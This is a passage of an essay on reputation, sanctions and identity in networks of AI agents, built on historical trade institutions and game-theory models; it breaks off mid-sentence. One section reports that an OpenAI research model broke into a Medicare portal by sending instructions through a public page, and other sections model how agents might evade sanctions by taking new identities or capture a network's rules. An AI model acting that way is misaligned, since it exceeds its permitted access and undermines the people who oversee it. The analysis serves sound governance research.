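An operator can already replace the model, one of the most valuable things it gets from a leading AI company. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. By 3 December it led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reported that month in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The best open models are still some months behind the best closed ones. But no company can withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so an operator that loses its account with a leading company can run an open model instead.

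How much an operator loses by having to use an older model depends on how fast the field is moving. If the value of the work it can do with the best available model grows by 5 per cent a month, a model six months behind is worth about 25 per cent less. If growth slows to 1 per cent a month, the same lag makes the model worth only about 6 per cent less. Leading companies therefore have the most power to discipline operators while progress is fast, and would lose most of that power if progress slowed, even if open models never caught up.

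Companies may not keep releasing open models. In mid-November Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg. Publishers can also try to make their models less useful for breaking rules. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi's training, The Next Web reported in October, but the model's score on a hacking test fell only from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still well above its predecessor's 33 per cent.

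An operator that loses access to an AI company's models can switch to open-weight models, which are a few months behind. But if every cloud company cut it off, it couldn't run a large model unless it owned the hardware. Cloud companies acting together would therefore be more effective gatekeepers than the companies that build the models.

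## Can a violation be traced to a member who cannot start afresh?

Cloud companies can cut off an operator only if they know that it broke the rules and can recognise it when it opens a new account. Merchants faced the same problem at the fairs of Champagne, the centre of Western Europe's long-distance trade around 1200. Sellers often showed samples and promised to deliver the rest later. A seller who sent worse goods than promised could leave before the buyer found out, and no court could then seize his property.

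### A judge who keeps a list

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how private judges could keep such merchants honest without police. In the model, traders meet in pairs and no two ever meet twice. If both deal honestly, each earns 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1 and leaves the partner with a loss. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Traders would do better to be honest if everyone knew how everyone else had behaved, because a cheat's next partner could punish him. But if traders know only about their own deals, they can't tell whether a new partner has cheated before, so they all cheat.

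The model's judge, called the "law merchant" after the merchants' own body of law, solves this by keeping a list of unpaid judgments. Each deal then has six steps.

1. Each trader may pay the judge a fee to learn whether the partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. Either may complain to the judge, at a cost, but only if he paid the fee in step 1.
4. If one trader cheated an honest partner, the judge awards damages to the victim.
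5. The cheat pays or refuses, and nobody can force him to pay.
6. The judge permanently records any award that the cheat has not paid.

Traders refuse to deal honestly with anyone who is on the list or hasn't paid the fee. Milgrom and colleagues' hardest case shows why each trader does his part. Cheating earns 7, the fee is one third, a complaint costs 3, and the discount factor is 0.9. Only half of what a cheat pays reaches the victim, so the damages the judge awards cost the cheat 6 and bring the victim 3.

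A trader pays the fee because otherwise his partner would know he could not complain, and would cheat him. A victim complains because the 3 he receives just covers the cost of complaining, though it does not make up for his original loss. The cheat pays damages because a clean record is worth two thirds in every later period, which has a present value of 6. Cheating gains only 6 more than honest trade, so the damages cancel the gain.

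In this example, all of these margins except the first are zero. If traders were slightly less patient, a clean record would be worth less than 6, so the cheat would refuse to pay. The judge could not fix this by lowering the award, because victims would then stop complaining.

The judge needs very little information, since the list shows only who still owes money. A cheat who pays what he owes keeps his good standing. At the real fairs, merchants did not have to ask about a trader's standing, because officials admitted only those in good standing.

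A dishonest judge can undo this by threatening to report a false judgment unless a trader pays a bribe. A trader who expects further demands will usually refuse, even though he loses that day's business. But extortion can also lead an honest trader to cheat. In the example, his later trade is worth 6, but if the bribe is only 0.5, he can pay it, cheat his next partner and stop trading, which leaves him with about 6.2. Milgrom and colleagues thought it would be harder still to stop a judge from taking money to hide a real judgment.

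The model also has only one trading centre. Milgrom and colleagues point out that merchants could cheat at a smaller fair and return to Champagne without losing their rights there. An AI operator could likewise cheat on one payment network and keep a clean record on another, unless the two share their lists. Every trader in the model also has a single permanent name.

### What the Maghribi letters show

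The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century, would have found it hard to change their names because their families and birthplaces identified them. They sent goods to representatives abroad, who could easily keep the goods or misreport the price. Greif (2012) argues in *The Maghribi traders* that representatives stayed honest mainly because a cheat would lose work from the whole group, which he calls a coalition.

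Greif also explains why merchants whom the cheat had not harmed would refuse to hire him. A man whom nobody else will hire has little future income to lose, so he is more likely to cheat his next employer. Each merchant does better to avoid him, so nobody needs to punish those who don't. Merchant guilds did have to enforce embargoes on their own members, because a ruler under embargo had more reason to treat the few remaining merchants well.

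The evidence comes mostly from letters that traders left in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. Around 1040, Ya‘qūb ibn ‘Allān in Egypt accused Yaḥyā ben Mūsā in Tunisia of holding back the proceeds of a sale. Yaḥyā complained that people had turned hostile and that his debtors were conspiring not to pay him. Shunning can do lasting harm even when an accusation fails. Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem, accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money, wrote that nobody would go into business with him. He eventually cleared his name, but according to the historian Jessica Goldberg he had little success in rebuilding his network.

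Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject this account, saying that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They argue that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with representatives, while a smaller web of trusted associates helped informally. In a 2008 draft of the article, they claimed that traders relied widely on the courts. In passages Greif quotes from the 2012 version, they instead said the documents could not show how much courts mattered compared with reputation.

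Part of the dispute is about translation. Edwards and Ogilvie took one letter to mean that Abūn's accuser had spoken in a court of law. Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered. He also finds at most four lawsuits between Maghribis over a representative's conduct in the works that Edwards and Ogilvie cite, and at most six court records of such disputes in the main published collection of 745 documents.

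These counts are weaker evidence than they look because, as with the Hansa's rare expulsions, a low count could mean either that the courts deterred cheating or that nobody trusted them, as Greif acknowledges. His better evidence is that the Jewish court awarded no damages, that its commercial cases could last for years, and that it had trouble finding people who moved away, such as one trader who avoided his former partner for about ten years.

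Nobody deposited the papers systematically, and no trader's complete correspondence survives. Edwards and Ogilvie suspect that records from Muslim courts, written in Arabic script, are missing. Greif answers that many Arabic documents did survive. The letters show that news of alleged misconduct travelled between Egypt and Tunisia, and that merchants outside a dispute sometimes acted on it. We can't tell from them how often cheats escaped, so we can't conclude that reputation alone would have been enough to deter cheating.

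Courts and reputation also worked together. Ya‘qūb appealed to a court several times without success, then threatened to tell Jewish communities everywhere what Yaḥyā had done. Greif accepts that courts helped make misconduct public. The judge in the law merchant model gets cheats to pay in the same way.

### The price of a new name

Changing a name is much easier online. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) modeled how this harms a community. In their model, players meet in random pairs each period. If both cooperate, each gets 1. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. After each period, a fixed share of players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but a new name is free.

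If players trusted newcomers, a player could cheat, take the extra 1, and return under a new name in the next period. In theory, the group could deter this by threatening to stop cooperating altogether whenever anyone cheats, but a single malicious player or careless mistake would then end cooperation for everyone.

Making newcomers "pay their dues" works better. Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it until they too are established. If 10 per cent of players leave each period, established players must cheat in about 58 per cent of their meetings with newcomers, and the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where mistakes sometimes happen, no other arrangement does significantly better. Distrust of newcomers is therefore a consequence of letting people change names freely, and it mostly harms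 people who have done nothing wrong.

The average payoff falls as turnover rises, to about 0.86 if 25 per cent of players leave each period. Above roughly 38 per cent, cheating every newcomer is no longer enough to deter violations, because too many offenders leave before they would be cheated as newcomers themselves. AI agents that exist for a single task have turnover far above that level, so their names need to belong to something that lasts longer than the agent.

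An entry fee could replace the dues, but people value money differently. Friedman and Resnick imagine wealthy players who value a given sum a hundredth as much as poor players do. With 10 per cent turnover, an honest player earns about 10 over an average stay. The fee would have to exceed 100 to stop the wealthy from cheating, and no poor player would pay that much.

A deposit is fairer because honest members get it back, but someone has to decide when a member forfeits it. In the first worked example, an offender who can return at once loses nothing by being expelled, so the deposit must be as large as the surety bond described earlier, a little over 40. If every new identity must wait five periods for full membership, a deposit of about 18 is enough, but each honest newcomer loses about 25 by waiting. A network could waive the wait for a new agent whose operator already has a good record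 and would lose that record if the agent cheated.

Friedman and Resnick propose an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given community, such as an auction site. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and signs the identifier without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the letter. Other members then know that the holder has only one such identifier, but neither they nor the intermediary know whose it is.

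This suits people better than companies, because one owner can set up many companies, so the intermediary would have to issue identifiers to the people who control an operator. Victims can also exclude an anonymous offender but cannot sue it, so recovering damages requires a registrar who can reveal the owner's name.

### Why a victim may keep quiet

A permanent name is of little use if victims do not report violations. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows that very harsh penalties can discourage victims from reporting. In its example, Ann, Bob and Carol meet in pairs at random times, and each decides how much effort to put in. When both people put in more effort, both benefit, but cheating becomes more tempting. Only the two people at a meeting see what happens, so if Ann cheats Bob, he is supposed to tell Carol, and both then shun Ann permanently.

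Suppose each pair's future meetings are worth as much as two meetings today. Any two people can then sustain an effort level of 2 without outside help. If everyone automatically learned of every offence, the group could sustain a level of 4. If others learn of Ann's offence only through Bob, the threat of being shunned can still keep her honest up to a level of about 2.6, provided he reports her.

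However, Bob has a reason to stay silent. Once the group has shunned Ann, he has only Carol left to lose, so Carol can safely trust him only at level 2. Telling her the truth and dealing honestly from then on is worth 6 to him. If he says nothing, Carol will put in 2.6, and he can gain about 9.2 by cheating her. He faces the same temptation at every level above 2, so permanent ostracism achieves no more than the pairs could separately.

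If Ann can eventually return, Bob wants to be in good standing when she does, so he has a reason to report her and deal honestly with Carol. Ali and Miller prove that temporary ostracism does strictly better than permanent ostracism if members are patient enough or the group is large enough. With the numbers above, a group of four is large enough.

Experimental evidence also favours shorter exclusions in some settings. In *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, Solda and Villeval found that a longer exclusion made people more cooperative after their return when the group had not chosen its length. When members voted on the length, this effect was weaker, and quicker readmission led to less retaliation.

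Ali and Miller's result depends on meetings being private. If a public record shows that Ann and Bob met, others can tell that Bob is hiding something if he doesn't say what happened. Permanent ostracism then works again, as long as Ann and Bob can prove what each of them did. If they can prove only that they met, both would rather certify that all went well.

Payment networks already record who paid whom and when, so they could permanently exclude members for offences that show up in those records, such as spending beyond a limit. A payment record does not show whether an agent did careless research or secretly copied a customer's data. The network depends on customers to report those offences, so it has more reason to offer offenders a way back or, like the law merchant, to make it worthwhile for victims to complain.

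### What counts as one AI member

Ann is one person with one past, but an AI agent may be one of a thousand copies of a model and may remember nothing of its last task. Its developer can retrain it, and its operator can rename it. A network therefore has to decide whose record an offence goes on.

| Who carries the record | What the record can show | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The instance (one running copy) | Which credential was used for the act | The operator can delete the copy and start another |
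| The model version | Faults that all its copies share | Retraining produces a new version |
| The developer | Careless training or testing | It cannot control copies of an open-weight model |
| The operator | Bad instructions, loose permissions, unpaid damages | Its owners can set up a new company |

The record of a single copy of a model is too short to reveal rare faults. Suppose a model cheats in one deal out of 1,000, and each copy makes ten deals before its operator deletes it. About 99 per cent of copies will finish with a clean record. A record that pools 1,000 copies covers 10,000 deals and will contain about ten cases of cheating. Copies that work under similar instructions probably behave alike, so the pooled record is evidence about each of them. Pooling the records of different people wouldn't reveal much about any one person, because people differ too much.

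But debts for damages should be charged to the operator rather than to the model's record, because the operator chooses the agent's instructions. If one operator tells its agent to cheat, excluding the model would punish every other operator that uses it. Registration schemes link each agent to its operator, which should also provide the deposit. Each model version should have a separate record of faults that appear under many operators, since only its developer can correct those.

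Retraining should not erase that record automatically, or a developer could get a fresh start by changing a few weights. A new version could begin with its predecessor's record and lose the bad entries once tests show the fault is gone. If the entries stayed forever, the developer would have less reason to fix the fault.

A further problem is that an agent without memory may not know in one round that it was penalised in the last. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) addresses this in a protocol for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base. The protocol enforces sanctions through access controls, which block the agent whether or not it remembers why. This prevents further damage but does not deter the agent. Deterrence requires someone who can foresee the penalty, such as the operator, or an agent that reads the rules before each task and cares what happens afterwards.

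In Johnson's protocol, an agent's identity is its API key, the code it uses to connect. Its basic reputation score is the number of good outcomes plus one, divided by the total number of outcomes plus two. An agent with two good outcomes and eight bad ones scores 0.25, but it can double its score by switching to a new key, which starts at 0.5. The protocol discourages this by giving newcomers the lowest voting weight, barring them from reviewing others' work, and sending their own work to a queue for closer checking. These restrictions are a form of Friedman and Resnick's dues. If an operator can get keys freely, honest newcomers will be distrusted along with agents that have switched keys.

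Johnson tested the voting rules in a simulation with 100 agents, and the rules selected good material more accurately than a simple majority vote. The simulation never used the graduated sanctions, so it provides no evidence that they work.

### A breach the victim did not notice

All these schemes assume that someone notices the violation. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. It got in without a password, by sending instructions through a public reporting page that the server then ran. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

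OpenAI discovered the intrusion only in mid-August, while reviewing old training and evaluation activity after a separate incident. It told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the event, in an email to a public inbox. OpenAI therefore took about eight weeks to detect the intrusion and almost four more to disclose it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that staff read the email the next day but did not notify Australia's signals intelligence agency until 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, describes officials as furious.

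Delay weakens the threat of exclusion even when the offender is eventually caught. In the first worked example, the threat is worth 27. If expulsion is delayed by three periods, the threat is worth only 19.7, so a violation that gains the agent 20 becomes worthwhile. The agent may also repeat the offence before it is expelled.

Scientists could detect the illegal CFC-11 in the air without a confession, but the Australian government learned of this intrusion because OpenAI told it. OpenAI says that it wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared early findings sooner. Nothing suggests that it was trying to avoid a penalty, but another operator might. Suppose the penalty for a breach is 100 and outsiders would discover the breach 10 per cent of the time. The average penalty for staying silent is then 10, so an operator will report itself only if the penalty for doing so is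 less than 10. If the penalty for a reported breach is 50, the penalty for a hidden breach that outsiders discover must be more than 500.

Even that works only if the operator knows what its agents did. OpenAI had records to search, but an operator that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware may keep none. To trace that operator's agent, a network would need records from the cloud companies, websites and payment services the agent uses.

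## Can a powerful member take over the rules?

A network cannot restrain a member who decides what counts as a violation, even if it can trace every violation. If members defect by breaking a rule or leaving, the others can respond. A member can also capture the network by staying and changing what the rules forbid, who judges violations, or who may join.

A more valuable network deters violations better, but it also gives a member more to gain by taking control of the rules. Suppose 100 members each gain 10 per period from a network and would have 4 outside it. A member who controlled the rules could charge each of the other 99 a fee of 5, and they would still do better to stay. The fees would bring in 495 per period. If membership became worth 20, the fee could rise to 15, because a larger v − o makes members more willing to obey whoever controls the rules.

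### How Venice's leading families closed the council

Trade made Venetian politics unusually open in the thirteenth century. Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, describe how a contract called the *colleganza* let poor men trade overseas. An investor who stayed at home put up the money, bore any loss and took three quarters of the profit. The merchant who took the goods abroad kept the other quarter. Zaccaria Stagnario, the grandson of a freed slave, sailed for Constantinople in 1199 with 300 pounds of another man's money. By 1207 he held office there and was financing other people's voyages.

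Merchants who grew rich this way entered the Great Council, the assembly that had restrained Venice's ruler, the doge, since 1172. Puga and Trefler collected 8,178 names from the council's membership lists for 1261 to 1296. By the mid-1290s, 50 families that had no seats in the early 1260s held 13 per cent of the seats, and 47 of the original 162 families had lost all of theirs. The powerful Zane family had dropped from ninth place to twenty-sixth.

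Leading families tried and failed four times between 1286 and 1296 to gain permanent control of admissions, then succeeded in February 1297. Anyone who had sat in the Great Council during the previous four years could return with only 12 votes from the Council of Forty, a smaller body that older families controlled. Outsiders had a harder route, and from 1310 they needed 30 of those 40 votes and two thirds of the Great Council. The Great Council stopped electing new members in 1319 and made membership fully hereditary in 1323.

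Puga and Trefler explain the timing with a model in which the council can close once its members are strong enough to defeat the people they shut out. Each council member counts as λ times as strong as an outsider, because the council controls the state's forces. Closing the council mainly harms middling merchants who hoped to join, so a revolt succeeds if

λ × H < M

where H is the council members' share of the population and M is the middling merchants' share. If λ is 4, a council with 10 per cent of the population can just hold off middling merchants who make up 40 per cent.

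Excluding outsiders from the best trade is harder, because it also harms the poor. The council, with a strength of only 40, would then face the other 90 per cent of the population. It has to admit the richest outsiders until it includes 20 per cent of the population, which gives it a strength of 80 against the remaining 80 per cent.

The real council also grew before it restricted trade. It had about 415 members on average before 1297 and about 950 by 1323. Of the 257 families in it by then, 107 had held no seats in the mid-1290s. Its leaders also built up their means of repression after an armed revolt in 1310 by creating the Council of Ten, which hunted down the rebels and later set up its own police force. Puga and Trefler think the revolt was a reaction to the closure, though other historians blame personal grievances or feuds between clans.

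The restrictions on trade followed between 1321 and 1329, when the state took over the galley convoys that carried silk, spices and bullion, and let only nobles bid to run the ships. A 1324 law also barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth.

Commoners took part in 51 per cent of the surviving *colleganza* contracts from 1241–1261 and 27 per cent of those from 1310–1323, but in only one of the 34 from 1324–1342. All 34 come from a single notary. Before 1324, 7 of his 44 contracts had involved commoners, and a fall to 1 in 34 would happen by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The contracts are therefore weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, and the laws are better evidence that nobles meant to exclude commoners. Commoners continued to trade bulk goods on less profitable routes.

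The group that benefited then shrank. Thirty people from 17 noble families owned 38 per cent of all galley shares between 1495 and 1529. In 1506 Michiel da Lezze told his son, who was running a galley, to join the other operators in forcing down the price of wool in Valencia. When the wool reached Venice, they colluded again to raise its price.

Established families did this when newcomers were overtaking them. The republic survived until 1797, so capture does not always ruin a network, and its victims cannot count on the network collapsing.

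### Guilds that shared a monopoly with the ruler

Venice's nobles controlled the state that made the rules, whereas most merchant guilds had to buy their privileges from a ruler. In *Social Capital and Collusion*, Dessí and Ogilvie (2003) argue that this exchange with rulers explains why guilds existed. They reject the theory that guilds arose to protect merchants from foreign rulers. They point out that most guilds were associations of local traders who did little business abroad, but all had privileges at home. Many could force outsiders to sell through guild members.

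In the model, a ruler wants to tax a town's trade but can't tell a good year from a bad one. Suppose the most anyone can extract is 100 in a good year and 40 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. A tax collector who knows which kind of year it was can report a bad one every time, hand over 40 and keep the rest. The ruler would do better to sell the right to collect the tax, but his collectors are too poor to pay in advance.

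Merchants who pool their capital can pay the ruler. Their guild gives him 30 before each trading season and 40 after it, so he receives 70 a year, the average of 100 and 40. In return, he lets the guild exclude competitors and charge monopoly prices.

At first the ruler gets the whole profit, on average. The guild can then use its position to remove rivals. In 1219, for example, the merchants of Goslar persuaded their ruler to ban every guild except their own. Once nobody else can run the town's trade, the guild can threaten to stop trading unless the ruler gives it a share of the profit. Dessí and Ogilvie think this helps explain why rulers welcomed foreign guilds and local guilds opposed them.

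In the model, a tax collector who keeps whatever he can hide taxes trade as heavily as it can bear, so buyers pay the same high price as they would under a guild. How much guilds harmed buyers therefore depends on whether rulers would otherwise have taxed trade more lightly.

Dessí and Ogilvie's examples show that guilds used the same penalty for very different purposes. In the thirteenth century, the merchant guild of Leicester threatened to expel any member who dealt with a certain Flemish merchant, who had broken its monopoly of the wool trade in the surrounding countryside. A guild could make the same threat to uphold an embargo against a ruler who robbed merchants. If a member would lose 27 by being expelled, the threat of expulsion stops him from gaining 20 by cheating a customer or by selling below the guild's price. Monopoly profits also make membership more valuable, so price-fixing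 strengthens the threat that enforces it.

Defenders of guilds can reply that a guild could both protect trade abroad and restrict it at home, since merchants obeyed its embargoes for fear of losing their home privileges. Dessí and Ogilvie accept that a monopoly on local exports could help a guild bargain with foreign rulers, but they consider this a by-product.

Even on the favourable view, a guild needed only enough privilege for the threat of expulsion to keep members in line. In the earlier example, home privileges worth £22 a year were enough to enforce a two-year embargo. A guild whose privileges were worth £200 a year to each member would have been charging outsiders far more than it needed to enforce its rules.

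### Exceptions for members who could leave

Other members often knowingly let a powerful member get its way. In *Controlling Institutions*, Stone argues that this happens because powerful states could do well outside the organisation, so they cannot credibly promise to obey a rule when they care intensely about the outcome. International organisations have therefore developed informal procedures that accommodate these states and keep them from leaving.

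The compliance condition gives the same result. With the starting values of the first worked example, a weak member would lose 54 if expelled, so if expulsion were certain, it would accept a one-time loss of 40 to obey a rule. A powerful member with an outside option of 8 would lose only 18 if expelled, so it would refuse. If the other members would lose 5 per period after it left and 30 from each exception, they do better to tolerate exceptions that happen less than once every six periods.

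If exceptions were more frequent, the member would not be worth keeping. Stone warns that powerful states damage an organisation's legitimacy and usefulness when they abuse their informal privileges. Verdier, in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, objects that Stone's explanation does not extend to countries of comparable power. Among equals, an exception for one country may harm another that could also leave, so the other members cannot satisfy both by tolerating the exception.

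### An appeals court without judges

At the World Trade Organization (WTO), the United States has gone beyond quiet exceptions by repeatedly blocking the appointment of new appeal judges as sitting judges' terms ran out. It could do this because members appoint judges by consensus, which lets any one member block an appointment. Panels judge trade disputes between members, and a seven-seat Appellate Body, which needs three judges for each case, is supposed to hear appeals. EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026) dates the loss of guaranteed binding appeals to 11 December 2019. The last judge's term ended in 2020.

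A panel's ruling does not bind the losing member while an appeal is pending. The loser can therefore stop the case by appealing to a court that has no judges. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* describes this as appealing "into the void".

The United States has used this escape itself. In January 2026 a panel ruled that some American tax credits broke WTO rules because they favoured domestic products (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*). The United States appealed at a meeting on 24 February, where it also blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

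By November it had done so 102 times. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), 132 members backed the latest proposal to fill the seats. At the same meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on American duties of up to 25 per cent, and the United States objected. An objection can only delay a panel, but if Brazil won, the United States could still appeal, and with the seats empty there would be no one to hear the case.

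The United States argues that the judges had taken over the rules first. METI, Japan's trade ministry, lists the American complaints, including that judges missed a 90-day deadline, stayed on cases after their terms had ended and treated their own reports as precedent. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) argues that limits on the judges keep the country from becoming subject to rules Congress has not approved. In November, American officials referred to 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019.

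Judges can also capture a network, so the complaint about overreach deserves an answer. But leaving the court empty does much more than correct overreach, because it lets every losing member, including the United States, avoid a final judgment. The blockade is a partial form of capture because it lets the United States remain a member while no judge can bind it, though it doesn't let the country write new trade rules.

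Members still find the rest of the system useful. They started 13 disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). In April 2020, nineteen members also announced a substitute for the missing court, an arrangement under which they take appeals to arbitrators.

The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026) reports that the arrangement reached 62 members and 60.4 per cent of world trade when Cambodia joined in September 2026. The member count includes each of the European Union's 27 states separately. China and Japan belong, but the United States does not, so the arrangement can settle appeals among its members but not in their disputes with the United States.

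### How Steem's users left a captured network

Users of Steem, a blockchain that publishes posts and pays the writers in tokens, made a more complete break in 2020. Token holders elected 20 main "witnesses", who ran the network and approved changes to its software. Steemit, the company behind the main website, held about a fifth of all tokens. It had acquired them when the network began and had said it would spend them on development and not vote with them.

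In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain called Tron, bought the company. The witnesses feared that he would use the company's tokens to replace them, so they changed the software to freeze those tokens. Sun saw this as an attack on property he had lawfully bought.

On 2 March three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, voted for witnesses who would undo the freeze, using tokens their customers had deposited for trading. Together with votes from Sun's side, this was enough to replace all 20 witnesses. Binance and Huobi later said they had thought the request was for a routine upgrade, and withdrew their votes. But tokens used for voting took 13 weeks to unlock, so the exchanges had tied up deposits that customers might want back.

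The voting rule made the takeover easier. An account could support up to 30 witnesses, and all its tokens counted for each one. A holder of 30 tokens could therefore beat opponents who held 50 and fill all 20 seats, as long as no other candidate had more than 25 tokens behind them. If each token had counted only once and seats had been allocated in proportion to votes, the holder would have won seven or eight.

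After the exchanges withdrew, neither side had the 17 witnesses it needed to change the software. On 20 March Sun's opponents started a new network called Hive. They copied Steem's posts and balances, so most users started with as many tokens on Hive as they had on Steem. They left out Steemit's disputed holding and gave no tokens to accounts that had supported the takeover. In May the witnesses who remained on Steem seized tokens worth about $5 million from 64 accounts, many of which belonged to Sun's opponents.

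Each side changed the rules against the other, so it is hard to say who captured Steem. The witnesses froze a holding because of how its new owner might use it, and Hive's founders punished people for how they had voted. The users who moved to Hive escaped Sun's control, but they relied on another small group to decide who would receive a full balance there.

### When leaving together is a remedy

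Most members of a captured network can't leave one at a time, because a network with a single user is worthless. Suppose a network is worth 10 to each user when everyone is on it and proportionally less when some leave, and its controller charges each user a fee of 3. If a share s of users has moved to a copy, a user gets 10 × s by moving and 10 × (1 − s) − 3 by staying. A user therefore gains by moving only if it expects more than 35 per cent of the others to move. Doubling the fee to 6 lowers that threshold to 20 per cent, but a user who expects to leave alone still stays.

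Hive's founders largely avoided this problem. Users whose balances were copied to Hive kept the originals on Steem, so they had little to lose by trying the new network and didn't have to guess how many others would move. Large exchanges also helped by agreeing to trade the new token.

Leaving together works less well when the most valuable part of a network is something the leavers can't copy.

| Network | What people could take with them | What they had to leave behind |
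|---|---|---|
| Venice's galley trade | Their skills and some capital | Convoys, colonies and privileges in foreign ports |
| The WTO's appeals court | Procedures and arbitrators | Final judgments against the United States |
| Steem | Software, posts and most balances | The name and the main website |

A register of AI agents is like Steem if anyone can copy its software and records. A network that mainly offers access to one company's data centres is closer to Venice, and its members would have to build or rent other data centres before they could leave.

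### Votes, standards and registries in AI networks

An AI network that gives each registered agent a vote would be very easy to capture, because an operator can create thousands of agents. Votes in proportion to deposits or business volume would be harder to multiply, but would favour the largest operators from the start. Like the exchanges in Steem, an agent that manages shares or tokens for its customers may also control the votes attached to them. A company whose agents serve a million customers could then win an election without owning any shares or tokens itself, and many of those customers might not know that they had a vote.

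Whoever writes a technical standard can disadvantage competitors without excluding them. If a new security check costs its author 1 per agent in each period and everyone else 4, the author gains an advantage of 3 per agent in each period over every rival. The check may also be a good one, which makes abuse hard to prove. Capable agents could draft proposals faster than volunteers on a standards committee could read them, so the committee might end up relying on the proposers' own summaries.

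Agents could also persuade the officials who make the rules. A network can ban bribes but not honest arguments, and an official with little time may welcome a well-drafted rule. In practice, the network can protect itself by requiring agents to identify their operators, recording their exchanges with officials, and giving opponents time to respond before a rule takes effect.

A company that runs a registry and also sells agents can use its power more simply, by suspending a rival. If the rival earns 10 per period and 40 per cent of its customers would switch to the registry owner's agents during a suspension, suspending it for five periods would bring the owner 20. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a suspension from strict enforcement. The earlier comparison of registries showed that several companies running agent schemes today have commercial interests in how those schemes work,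 though that alone is not evidence of abuse.

Companies may therefore capture these networks long before any agent tries to. People could also try to keep control by letting AI agents trade but not vote, much as Venice's nobles let commoners trade before 1324. In Puga and Trefler's model, such an arrangement lasts only while those with votes are stronger than those without. To preserve it, people might have to give votes to the strongest agents, who would then help decide how the network treated people.

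### Safeguards and their costs

A cap on each operator's votes works only if the network can tell which companies belong to the same operator. Under a 5 per cent cap, an operator entitled to 40 per cent of the votes could recover its full influence by splitting into eight companies. The cap therefore has to apply to whoever ultimately controls the companies, which requires the kind of identity checks that stop offenders from rejoining under a new identity. By Stone's argument, a cap may also give a powerful operator less reason to stay, because it would have little say over the rules.

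A waiting period is an easier defense. Later in 2020, Hive's developers added a 30-day wait before newly locked tokens could be used to vote on witnesses. An exchange can no longer swing an election overnight with its customers' deposits, and the customers have a month to notice and object. The delay doesn't stop a patient buyer who acquires votes openly.

Requiring a large majority for rule changes makes a takeover harder, but it also protects anyone who has already taken over. Venice's families raised the number of votes needed for admission after they had gained control. A network could instead require a large majority to restrict membership and a small one to restore it.

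Separate judges would stop a registry owner from deciding cases about its competitors, but someone has to appoint the judges. The WTO's substitute arrangement draws its arbitrators at random from a pool of ten. If a member had influence over three of the ten, those three would make up a majority of a random panel of three about 18 per cent of the time, and with influence over five, the figure would rise to 50 per cent. Random selection therefore stops a member from choosing the judges for a particular case, but the member could still get friendly judges appointed to the pool over several years.

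The network also has to decide what happens when members can't agree on new judges. It could let the old ones stay until replacements arrive, though one of the American complaints was that judges had kept serving after their terms ended. Choosing replacements at random from a list agreed in advance would meet that complaint and still deny any member a veto. If a seat stayed empty anyway, the lower ruling could take effect after a fixed time, so nobody would gain by keeping the court empty.

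Portable records let members take their reputations to another network. In the earlier example, an honest newcomer lost about 25 by waiting five periods for full membership. If the new network accepts old records, members who leave a captured network avoid that loss, so whoever controls the old network has to treat them better to keep them. The records must include violations as well as good conduct, or offenders could use them to escape punishment. Other organisations need to hold copies before any dispute starts, because whoever controls a captured registry could withhold or alter the records.

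## How AI agents respond to reputation and sanctions in experiments

Portable records and the other safeguards work only on members who change their behavior when misconduct would harm their own interests. People do this in laboratory games. AI agents have now played many of the same games, and their responses vary widely by model and by type of sanction.

### How people behave when a group can expel them

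Most of these experiments use some form of the public goods game. Each player receives money and decides how much to put in a shared pot. The experimenter enlarges the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who put nothing in. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by holding back.

In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) had groups of 16 students play for 15 periods. Each student received 10 experimental dollars per period to keep or put in a shared pot, and every dollar in the pot paid 0.2 to each student. Each student therefore earned 32 per period if everyone contributed everything, and 10 if nobody contributed. In the ordinary game, without expulsion, contributions began at 67 per cent of the money, fell to 31 per cent by the third period and ended at 8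 per cent.

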